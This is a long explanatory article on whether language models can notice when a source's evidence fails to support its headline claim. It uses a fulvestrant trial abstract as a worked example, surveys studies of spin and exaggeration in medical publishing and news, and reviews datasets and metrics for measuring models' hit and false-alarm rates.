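# Training language models to notice when a source's evidence undercuts its own framing

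## What it means for a source's evidence to undercut its framing

Many people ask language models to summarise news articles, government reports and research papers. Often they never open the original, so the summary determines what they believe about it. This causes trouble when a source gets its facts right but draws a conclusion that those facts do not support, because an accurate summary will repeat the conclusion. Researchers have started to study whether models notice this, whether they tell the reader, and whether training can improve them without also teaching them to find fault with sound work.

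A source is an article, report or paper that the model reads. Its headline claim is the main conclusion it states, which may appear in the title, opening paragraph or abstract. Its framing is broader than the headline claim and is the conclusion it leads readers to by any means, including emphasis, word choice and omissions. A mismatch occurs when the evidence a source presents or cites does not support its headline claim.

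Medical researchers call one version of this "spin". *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues wrote for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Under that definition, spin is the use of "specific reporting strategies, from whatever motive" to present the treatment as beneficial anyway, or to draw attention away from the main result. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* defines it more broadly, as any reporting that distorts the interpretation of results so that they look more favourable. Motive does not matter under either definition, and *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature* explicitly includes unintentional cases, so an author who sincerely believes in a drug can write a spun abstract. Spin always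 makes results look better, but a source's framing can also depart from its evidence in other ways, as when a newspaper exaggerates a small danger.

### A worked example: fulvestrant against anastrozole

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether spin sways 22 language models, reprints a breast cancer abstract with the drug names masked. The original abstract is from *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002). The researchers randomly assigned 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment to monthly injections of fulvestrant or daily pills of anastrozole. The primary end point, the outcome the trial was designed to test, was the time until the cancer progressed again.

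For that outcome the abstract gives a hazard ratio of 0.92, a confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14 and a P value of .43. The authors concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole" and that the efficacy end points slightly favoured it.

The hazard ratio compares how fast patients in the two groups were getting worse. A value of 1 would mean the same rate in both, and 0.92 means a rate 8% lower on fulvestrant. The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well (95.14% confidence in the original, which the reprint rounds to 95%). Here it runs from a rate 26% lower on fulvestrant to one 14% higher, so the trial does not settle which drug is better. The P value means that if the two drugs worked equally well, trials like this one would still show a difference at least this large about 43% of the time by chance. Researchers usually want that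 figure under 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

The abstract also gives median times to progression of 5.4 months on fulvestrant and 3.4 on anastrozole. The two-month gap seems like more than 8% because the median only marks when half of a group has progressed, while the hazard ratio is calculated from the whole follow-up.

A trial that finds no significant difference between two drugs has not shown that they are equally good. An ordinary trial comparing two drugs is a superiority trial. As *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains, the researchers start by assuming that the treatments are equally effective and look for data improbable enough to reject that assumption. Failing to reject it does not prove it. A trial with ten patients would nearly always come out nonsignificant, even if one drug were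 much worse. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls treating a nonsignificant result as proof of equivalence a fundamental misinterpretation that has survived years of warnings. The mistake was common in the 1990s. Greene and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, looked at 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence and found that 59 based the claim on a nonsignificant superiority test.

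A non-inferiority test is a proper way to show that one drug is no worse than another. The researchers pick a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors and patients could accept, and check whether the whole confidence interval stays on the right side of it. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, they should specify and justify the margin in advance. Otherwise, they could choose the margin that gives the result they want. The upper end of the fulvestrant interval is 1.14, for example, so fulvestrant passes with a margin of 1.25 and fails with a margin of 1.10. Drug regulators take this problem seriously. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) replaces, among other things, an older document devoted to switching between superiority and non-inferiority.

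The abstract mentions no non-inferiority margin for this trial. Several of the same researchers published a combined analysis of the trial and its European counterpart in 2003. In that analysis, *Fulvestrant versus anastrozole for the treatment of advanced breast carcinoma*, Robertson, Osborne and colleagues state that the trials were designed to show superiority and that the non-inferiority test was "retrospectively applied". The researchers tested whether fulvestrant was no worse than anastrozole only after failing to show that it was better.

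The conclusion is therefore overstated, though it has some basis. The data count against fulvestrant being much worse, but they do not establish that it is "at least as effective", and that wording makes a trial that missed its goal sound like a success. A second trial of the same drug shows how little can be concluded from a nonsignificant difference alone. *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) reports a comparison with tamoxifen, an older hormone drug, in 587 patients. The hazard ratio was 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.44 and a P value of .09. This difference was also nonsignificant, but the interval extends to a 44% higher rate of progression on fulvestrant, and the researchers could not demonstrate non-inferiority.

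The remark about end points "slightly favoring" fulvestrant is also weakly supported. Tumours shrank in 17.5% of patients on each drug. When patients whose disease stayed stable for 24 weeks are counted too, the rates were 42.2% on fulvestrant and 36.1% on the other drug, again not a significant difference. The one significant result was duration of response, with medians of 19.0 months on fulvestrant and 10.8 on the other drug among patients who responded. But only about 35 of the roughly 200 women in each group responded, so those medians rest on very few people. A separate calculation over all patients also favoured fulvestrant, by a ratio of 1.35. For the parallel European trial, Vergote and Robertson report corresponding medians of 15.0 and 14.5 months.

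### Kinds of mismatch, and where the evidence sits

Claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant result is one kind of mismatch, and Khan and colleagues list it as a standard form of spin. Several other kinds also occur outside medicine.

- The claim is wider than the sample. Cochrane's *Fulvestrant in the treatment of postmenopausal women with advanced hormone-sensitive breast cancer*, a 2017 review from an organisation that pools medical evidence, covers nine trials, and all but one used a 250 mg dose. The standard dose is now 500 mg. A headline about how fulvestrant performs today would stretch most of those trials past what they tested, as the reviewers themselves warn.
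- The wording is causal and the evidence is a correlation. Suppose a survey finds that people who use their phones late at night sleep badly, and the headline is "Phones ruin sleep". Perhaps bad sleepers reach for their phones because they are awake anyway.
- A secondary result stands in for the primary one. If Osborne and colleagues had titled their paper after the duration of response, it would be a pure case.
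- A relative figure hides a small absolute one. A drug that cuts a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 has halved it, and "halves the risk" is all that many readers will see.
- The cited study found something else. A later review, *Fulvestrant in the treatment of hormone receptor‐positive/human epidermal growth factor receptor 2‐negative*, tells readers that early studies demonstrated fulvestrant's non-inferiority to tamoxifen, and describes a trial with groups of 313 and 274 patients. Those add up to 587. It is the tamoxifen trial in which, by Vergote and Robertson's account, non-inferiority could not be shown.

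How easy these are to catch often depends on what the reader has available. A mismatch is visible if a careful reader can find it in the text, as in the fulvestrant abstract, where the interval and the P value appear a few lines above the conclusion they don't match. Finding a hidden mismatch takes something more, such as the full paper, the cited study or outside knowledge. Nobody could catch the tamoxifen error from the later review alone.

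The same fulvestrant abstract also has problems that can't be seen in its text. Boutron and colleagues rewrote it without spin for an earlier experiment on doctors, and their version includes results that the original left out. Time to treatment failure, another secondary end point, showed no significant difference (hazard ratio 0.96, P = .69). At the time of the analysis, 73 women on fulvestrant (35.4%) and 65 on anastrozole (33.5%) had died. The original also doesn't mention that the trial aimed to show superiority.

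It would be unfair to give a model only the abstract and mark it down for missing the deaths. The model can still point out that the abstract claims one drug is at least as good as another but reports no margin. A test that mixes visible and hidden mismatches without labelling them will not distinguish poor judgement from missing information.

### Why a faithful summary can pass the mismatch on

A faithful summary contains only what is in the source. People who test summarising systems put a lot of effort into faithfulness because language models sometimes invent facts, which a checker can catch by comparing the summary with the original. That comparison can't catch a mismatch between the source's own framing and its evidence. For example, "Fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole" is in the abstract, so a summary that repeats it passes.

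Human writers also repeat a source's mismatch between framing and evidence. Oncology News International's *Fulvestrant Compares Favorably to Anastrozole in Two Clinical Trials*, a trade report on the preliminary results, opens by saying that the drug "appears to be at least as good". Time to progression in the North American trial appears much further down, marked "not significant" in brackets, after what the reporter calls a 9-month advantage in duration of response. The reporter invented nothing, but the order of the results is more favorable to the drug than in the 2002 abstract, where time to progression comes first.

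Looking for mismatches also differs from ordinary fact-checking, which tests whether a claim is true. The two can give opposite results. When the Cochrane reviewers pooled their nine trials, they got a hazard ratio of 0.95 with an interval of 0.89 to 1.02, much narrower than in 2002, and they too concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective as the drugs it was compared with. So Osborne and colleagues may well have been right about fulvestrant, even though their abstract did not show it.

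| Check | What the checker compares | Verdict on "at least as effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The summary with the source | Passes, since the authors wrote it |
| Mismatch | The source's claim with the source's evidence | Fails: a nonsignificant superiority test, no margin reported |
| Truth | The claim with everything known | Probably passes, given the later pooled trials |

If a developer rewards a model for disputing claims that later turned out false, the model may learn to recall facts about the world. That skill is useful, but it will not help with a paper published yesterday, because the model has nothing to recall about it.

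### Repeating, toning down, flagging

A summariser that meets a mismatch can do one of three things.

It can repeat the claim: fulvestrant works at least as well as anastrozole.

The model can silently tone the claim down and write that the trial found no significant difference in time to progression. This is accurate and may be enough for someone who reads nothing else. But readers do not learn that the authors concluded something stronger, and will be puzzled or misled if they see the stronger version elsewhere. It is also easy to get the milder wording wrong. "The two drugs performed similarly" sounds more modest than the original but still implies that they are equivalent. A researcher who sees only the milder sentence also cannot tell whether the model noticed the problem or hedges everything.

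Or it can flag the claim, naming both the claim and the specific evidence that fails to support it. For this abstract, the flag might read: "The conclusion that fulvestrant is at least as effective is not supported, because the difference on the main outcome was not significant, the data allow for a rate of progression up to 14% higher with fulvestrant, and the abstract reports no non-inferiority margin." Anyone with the abstract can check that in a minute. "Readers should interpret these findings with caution" is not a flag, because it could be said of any paper.

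A model that flags mismatches between evidence and framing may also flag sound claims, so evaluating it requires two measures. The hit rate is the share of real mismatches that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose half of 100 abstracts contain a mismatch. A model that objects to all 100 has a perfect hit rate, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so its flags don't help readers tell which abstracts are sound. Contrarian bias is this tendency to dispute sources whether or not their evidence supports them. The goal is selective criticism, which means flagging the mismatches and leaving the supported claims alone.

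A later fulvestrant trial shows how a model could be too suspicious of a source's framing. A company press release, reposted by Pipeline Review as *20% reduction in disease progression vs anastrozole, a current standard treatment option*, announces that the drug beat anastrozole. The company has an obvious interest in the result, the headline figure is relative, and the P value of .049 is barely under the usual threshold. But the researchers designed the trial to show superiority, and it did. The release also gives the absolute figures, a median of 16.6 months without progression against 13.8, and Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Faslodex* describes the 2.8-month gain as non-trivial. A fair reader could call the evidence thin, but a model would be wrong to call the claim unsupported.

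People who remove spin can also overcorrect. The rewritten 2002 abstract concludes that fulvestrant "was not more effective" than its comparator. Read literally, this claims more than the evidence supports, because the interval allows for a rate of progression 26% lower on fulvestrant. The evidence supports the weaker statement that the trial did not show fulvestrant to be more effective. A model that learned to copy the rewrite would replace one unsupported conclusion with another.

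## How often human readers find sources claiming more than they show

In studies of medical publishing, trained readers compare the conclusions of published trials with their findings and count the mismatches. The most widely used method comes from Isabelle Boutron and colleagues' *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010).

Researchers in one study began with 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and no significant difference on it. Spin is easier to identify in these reports because a fair report of such a trial cannot present it as a success on its main question. Two readers filled in a standard form for each report, marking spin separately in the title, the abstract and the main text. They found it in 13 titles (18%), in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%)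 and in the conclusions of 36 main texts (50%). In 17 abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness.

Other teams have since done the same in many specialties. Khan and colleagues coded 93 cardiovascular trials from six leading journals and found spin in 53 abstracts (57%) and 62 main texts (67%). In *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled*, Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025) found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%), counting their titles. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found a lower rate, 33% of abstracts. The rate was higher in children's dentistry, where Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023) found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%) in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports a median of 60.5% of abstracts across five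 earlier measurements on trials of this kind.

Much of this spin is mild. Khan and colleagues graded a conclusion as "high" spin if it did not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and called for no further trials. Only 5 of their 93 abstracts had high spin, while 30 had low-level spin. High spin was more common in the older studies in the review, appearing in 141 of 474 abstracts (30%).

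The most common form of spin is to emphasize a result other than the main one. Hamdan and colleagues found 84 instances of spin in the abstracts they examined, 31 of which emphasized a significant secondary outcome. Khan and colleagues found 13 abstracts whose results sections focused on secondary outcomes and 10 that focused on subgroups of patients. Such results can easily arise by chance. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In their conclusions, 9 of the 93 cardiovascular abstracts claimed that treatments were equivalent because the difference between them was not significant, the same error as in the fulvestrant abstract.

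Authors can also keep the focus on the primary outcome but describe it hopefully. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the main strategy in trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Authors wrote of "encouraging" results or a "trend" towards improvement. In one trial, the authors called the regimen an important option even though the hazard ratio was 0.847 with a P value of .477, which is weak evidence of any effect.

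### Why the rates do not apply to all papers

Most of the teams looked only at trials with nonsignificant primary results, where authors have the most reason to spin their findings, so these figures don't show that more than half of all medical abstracts mislead readers. Khan and colleagues started with 229 trials that had a clear primary outcome and kept the 93 with a nonsignificant result, of which 53 had spin in the abstract. If none of the other 136 abstracts contained spin, the rate for all 229 would be 23%. The true rate is probably higher, since successful trials can be oversold too.

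Singstock and colleagues found spin in 25 of 71 trial reports (35%). It appeared in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%), but in only 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). The other two cases came from three trials that stopped too early to assess. The overall rate therefore depends on the proportion of trials with significant primary outcomes, which also affects how much a reader should trust a model's flag.

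Spin also covers more than unsupported headline claims. Singstock and colleagues judged that the conclusion agreed with the primary result in 63 of the 71 reports, so at least 17 of the 25 reports with spin must have had a conclusion that agreed with the result. The spin in those reports was in their tone or emphasis.

The highest rates come from the broadest definitions. In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) applied a seven-item checklist to 160 abstracts and counted an abstract as spun if it did not mention side effects, which was true of 90% of them. Overenthusiastic interpretation of nonsignificant results, which is closer to a mismatch between evidence and framing, appeared in 77%, and the researchers concede that they may have applied the checklist too strictly. In *Spin reporting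 is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, the rate is 130 of 147 (88%) if emphasising a treatment's benefits in a small preliminary trial counts as spin, but 40 of 147 (27%) if only presenting nonsignificant or unfeasible results as effective counts.

Reviews that pool other studies can also claim more than they show. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found spin in 28 of 54 abstracts on arm and hand surgery. In nearly all of the 28, the reviewers claimed a benefit despite signs of biased reporting or weaknesses in the trials they pooled.

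All these counts leave out mismatches in the other direction. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 94 trial reports with 120 nonsignificant comparisons between treatments. For 65 of the comparisons (54%), the authors concluded that the treatment had no benefit, but a nonsignificant result cannot show lack of benefit or equivalence. Only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions. A coder looking for spin would miss all 65 because the wording does not favor the treatment.

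### How far coders agree

Two careful readers do not always see spin in the same places. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Hamdan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each of their coders marked about half the abstracts as spun, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so a kappa of 0.67 would mean that they agreed on about 83% of the 66 abstracts and disagreed on roughly 11 before discussion. Khan and colleagues report kappas between 0.64 and 0.79 for different parts of the article.

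These figures are respectable, but they come from trials with a clearly identified primary outcome. Tier and colleagues did not require one, and more than a quarter of their trials had no stated primary outcome. Their coders reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether an abstract mentioned side effects, which takes little judgement, but only 0.35 on overenthusiastic interpretation and 0.28 on unjustified treatment recommendations. The coders struggled with vague phrases such as "seems promising", and sometimes could not tell whether a higher score on a walking measure was good or bad.

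The coders' lowest kappa was 0.10, on an item where they agreed 92.5% of the time. The item asked whether authors had left out results that favoured the comparison treatment, and the final answer was yes for only 2 of the 160 abstracts. When almost every answer is no, raw agreement can be high even if coders cannot reliably find the rare cases.

Coders normally settle their disagreements by discussion, so the published rates reflect a consensus and don't show which abstracts were close calls. A language model that disagrees with the consensus on one of those abstracts is not necessarily wrong.

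### Press releases and news stories

Many people learn about research from news stories, which are often based on press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for stronger advice than the paper gave, stronger causal wording about a correlation, and claims about humans from research on animals or cells. They ranked causal wording on a seven-step scale, with "might increase" above "associated with" and below "increases", and counted a press release or story as exaggerated if its wording ranked higher than the paper's.

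Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News stories in 2011, after an exaggerated / unexaggerated release | News stories in 2014–15, after an exaggerated / unexaggerated release |
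|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The link between press releases and news stories held for causal claims and claims about humans. This is a correlation, but it is plausible that releases influence stories, since journalists in a hurry rely on what the press office sends them. Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage in either study.

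The link disappeared for advice, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their coding rule was the reason. The rule counted advice as exaggerated if it was not in the paper. For example, if a study associated chocolate with a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a reminder not to eat too much of it, the reminder counted as exaggerated advice.

Small changes in the rule for causal claims also affect the measured rate of overstatement. Readers do not consistently see "might cause" as stronger than "linked to", so a later analysis of the 2011 releases counted only statements that one thing does or can cause another. This lowered the rate from 33% to 19%. Using the same stricter rule, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the rate dropped from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early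 2015, just after Sumner and colleagues had published, but they could not rule out ordinary fluctuation.

All these comparisons take the paper as the standard, so if the paper overstates its findings and the release copies it, the coders record no exaggeration. This happens often. In the 2020 study, about 40% of 168 papers based on correlations already made causal claims. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues traced spin from abstracts into the news in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012). The press release and the news repeated the abstract's spin for 16 of the 17 trials that had it, while the press release added spin for only 3 of the 24 trials whose abstracts had none.

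More recent work on news has the same limit. Heston (2024), in *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media*, compared each of 50 trials with one news report about it, and judged that 43 reports matched the paper's conclusion and seven overstated it. One headline stated as fact that a supplement reduced heart problems, although the researchers had written "might". Only 14 of the reports mentioned any limitation of the study, so a reader of the other 36 would have had little chance of spotting a weak conclusion.

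At the other extreme, *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that 88% of stories highlighted in Google News contained spin. That count included stories that left out side effects or relied on one patient's experience. The original study, *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health*, notes that the coding was partly subjective and covered only three country editions.

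In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) used automatic scoring to compare 61 press releases about a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts with the abstracts of the papers they described. Words such as "cause" and "increase" scored two points, "suggest" and "linked" one, and "associated" none, and each text's score was the average. By this measure, 39 releases (64%) used stronger causal language than the abstract. But the method scores "causes" the same way even in "no evidence that it causes", and it counts a release as stronger however small the difference in scores. The release with the largest gap contained only one word from the list, so that word alone determined its score.

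These samples come from medicine and health, so the percentages do not apply to think-tank reports, government papers, or news about politics or economics. Those sources would also be harder to code. Medical researchers usually name a trial's main outcome before the results are in, which gives coders something fixed to compare with the conclusion. Policy writers seldom do this, so coders would first have to agree on what the evidence was supposed to show.

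### What spin does to readers

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin changes experts' minds. They took abstracts of cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and a spun conclusion, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. Yun and colleagues later gave the same abstracts, including the fulvestrant one, to language models. Boutron's team randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials or reviewing research grants, to read one version of one abstract and rate how beneficial the treatment was from 0 to 10.

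Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points higher (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be negligible or fairly substantial. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Perhaps some of them sensed that something was wrong but still thought better of the treatment. The lower rating for rigour may also reflect missing results, since at least one spun abstract, for fulvestrant, left out results that the rewritten version reported.

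Patients reacted more strongly to spin. Boutron and colleagues recruited 900 people, nearly all patients, from an online health community for the 2019 trials. Each person read one news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin. There was a separate trial for each type of research, and each trial used ten stories. Participants rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

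| Research behind the story | Mean rating with spin | Mean rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are large, between about two thirds and nine tenths of a standard deviation. With spin, a story about laboratory research raised as much hope as one about a late-stage trial. More than half the participants said they relied on health news for decisions about their own health.

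The design probably makes spin look more powerful than it is in ordinary news. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin. They also added cautions to the rewritten versions. One story about animal research, for example, now said that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients. Some of the difference must come from such warnings, which would make almost anyone less hopeful.

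None of these experiments can show whether readers who saw the versions without spin judged the evidence better or were just more doubtful. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test stories about treatments that clearly worked, with and without the added cautions. If the cautions had lowered readers' ratings just as much for these stories, they would have been making readers distrust medical news in general.

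## Labelled datasets of claims and evidence

To find out whether a model judges evidence or just distrusts what it reads, researchers need texts for which they already know the right answer, including texts whose claims are sound. The largest collections come from work on automated fact-checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, show the usual layout of a record:

| Part | Content |
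|---|---|
| Claim | The Rodney King riots happened in the most populous US county |
| First evidence sentence | Wikipedia's article on the riots places them in Los Angeles County |
| Second evidence sentence | Wikipedia's article on Los Angeles County calls it the country's most populous |
| Label | Supported |

The other possible labels are "refuted" and "not enough information".

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the original sentence looked for evidence and chose a label. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68. They were instructed to rely on the evidence sentences alone. For example, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

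The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 51% of claims, but it got both the label and any required evidence right for only 32%. Some of the gap may come from valid evidence that the annotators missed. In the remaining cases, the system chose the right label without finding evidence to justify it.

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, applied the same format to science. Their dataset, SciFact, pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with research abstracts and marks the sentences that justify each label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two newer datasets that extend the task, SciFact-Open and CliniFact. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real-world claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations and included a fourth label for conflicting evidence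 or cherry-picking.

None of the three tests whether a document's conclusion fits its own data. Annotators wrote FEVER's claims, so there is no author's conclusion to examine. AVeriTeC's cherry-picking label is closer to the problem, but annotators assign it by comparing a claim with evidence from across the web. SciFact treats the abstract as the evidence, although much of the spin is in abstracts. An annotator given the 2002 abstract and the claim that fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole could reasonably choose "supported" and mark the authors' concluding sentence as the reason.

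### Headlines and the articles beneath them

A headline and its article come from the same publication, so comparing them is closer to the task. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, supplied 50,000 pairs of headlines and article texts, labelled by whether the text agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated. In *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018) criticise the dataset because many of the "unrelated" pairs came from swapping headlines among only 1,683 articles, so each text appears about 30 times.

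A headline can also be a bad match for a text on the same topic. *BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga", printed above an advertisement for a beginners' yoga course. The advertisement never explains what happens if you do yoga.

To build a dataset large enough to train a neural network on mismatches of this kind, Yoon and colleagues collected more than four million articles, nearly everything the South Korean press published between January 2016 and October 2017. They created mismatches by copying paragraphs from one article into another on a similar topic, so that a change of subject would not reveal the insertion. They kept the inserted text below half of the total length. Unaltered articles were the matching examples. The training set has 1.7 million articles, half of them altered, and the test set has 100,000.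 A program assigned all the labels, and human readers checked a sample of 1,000.

The best model reached 90.4% accuracy, but the task is easier than it sounds, because a model can succeed by finding the paragraphs that belong to a different story. A journalist wrote the headline for the original article, so it still fits most of the altered version. A coherent article with an exaggerated headline has no paragraphs from another story, and if one passed the researchers' filters, it is labelled a match.

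Yoon and colleagues also tried their models on 232,261 newer articles. Random samples contained too few mismatched headlines for a proper test, so the researchers read the articles that the models ranked as most suspicious. For the better model, all of the top 25 were real mismatches, as were 82% of the top 250 (about 205 articles). Nobody knows how many other mismatches the model missed.

The labels may also depend on the reader's politics. In a survey of 100 online workers, liberal participants saw less mismatch in articles from a liberal outlet than in those from a conservative one, while the other participants rated the two outlets about the same.

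### What a news preview leaves out

On social media, people often see only an article's headline and picture. Both can be accurate and still give a false impression of the article. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built MM-Misleading, a dataset of 6,000 headline-and-picture previews, half of which are misleading.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each labelled the previews. Each model first read only the preview and wrote down what a reader would conclude from it, then did the same for the article. Finally, it judged whether the preview had left out something that changed the nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone. The researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed. Three people then checked the 1,000 test examples and found more than 94% of the labels correct.

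The results include both measures needed here, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The table compares two sizes of one model, each with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Sound previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 42% | 5% |
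| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion, thinking | 76% | 19% |

With thinking, the small model caught many more misleading previews, but it also wrongly flagged so many sound ones that its accuracy rose only from 68% to 70%. The large model caught no more misleading previews with thinking and raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model mistakes harmless differences for signs of deception. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest accuracy, 87%, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

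The researchers discarded every preview on which the two labelling models disagreed, which removed many of the borderline cases where judgement matters most. The dataset also treats the full article as true, so if a reporter misread a study and the headline faithfully repeats the error, the preview counts as sound.

### Claims inside research papers

Two datasets deal with whole papers. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, CLAIM-BENCH, which contains over 300 pairs of claims and evidence from 100 papers on artificial intelligence. Four doctoral students marked the claims and linked each one to its evidence. The researchers then asked six language models to find the same passages.

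The models were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's passages that the annotators had also marked) with recall (the share of the annotators' passages that the model found). The best F1 was 0.59 for claims, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.47 for evidence, from GPT-4-Turbo. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The annotations are also an uncertain standard. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, the two sets of annotations matched with an F1 of 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. Sentence by sentence, the kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for evidence was only 0.30, partly because several passages can support the same claim.

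CLAIM-BENCH's annotators recorded whether the evidence justified each claim, and the models were prompted to make the same judgement. But the published scores measure only how well the models found passages, so a model could call every unsupported claim justified without losing points.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores how well claims fit their evidence. Its dataset has 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Eight language models selected these claims, along with evidence from the rest of each paper. They also rated each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with individual peer reviews. The test set uses the averages of these ratings as the correct answers.

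The researchers measured success with a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and falls when one set is consistently too high or too low. Without fine-tuning, the best models reached 0.49. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.58 when given the figures as well as the text, and its ratings were off by 0.15 on average.

Models supplied the ratings, so a model that does well has mainly learned to match other models' ratings. Two human experts rated 30 of the more than 10,000 claims, and their agreement with the automatic ratings was 0.62 on a scale similar to kappa. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

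James and colleagues also reworded a claim from a published paper several times without changing the evidence. The paper is about how embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model, move during training. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and the fine-tuned model's output included the explanation that the evidence consisted of experiments and plots. A version that began "Our observations suggest", and described the movement as one of several things happening, scored 0.1.

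Those ratings are sensible, but a model that had only learned to penalise the word "prove" and favour "suggest" would have given much the same ones. To rule that out, the researchers would need to keep "We formally prove", add an actual proof and check whether the score fell.

### Exam questions on medical articles

Medical students in France sit an exam in which they read a research article and answer questions about its design, statistics and weaknesses. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) collects 534 questions on 37 articles from official and mock exams. One question, on a trial of blood plasma for severe Covid-19, asks for the study's main limitation. The options include the number of participants, the choice of primary end point and the trial's location in Argentina.

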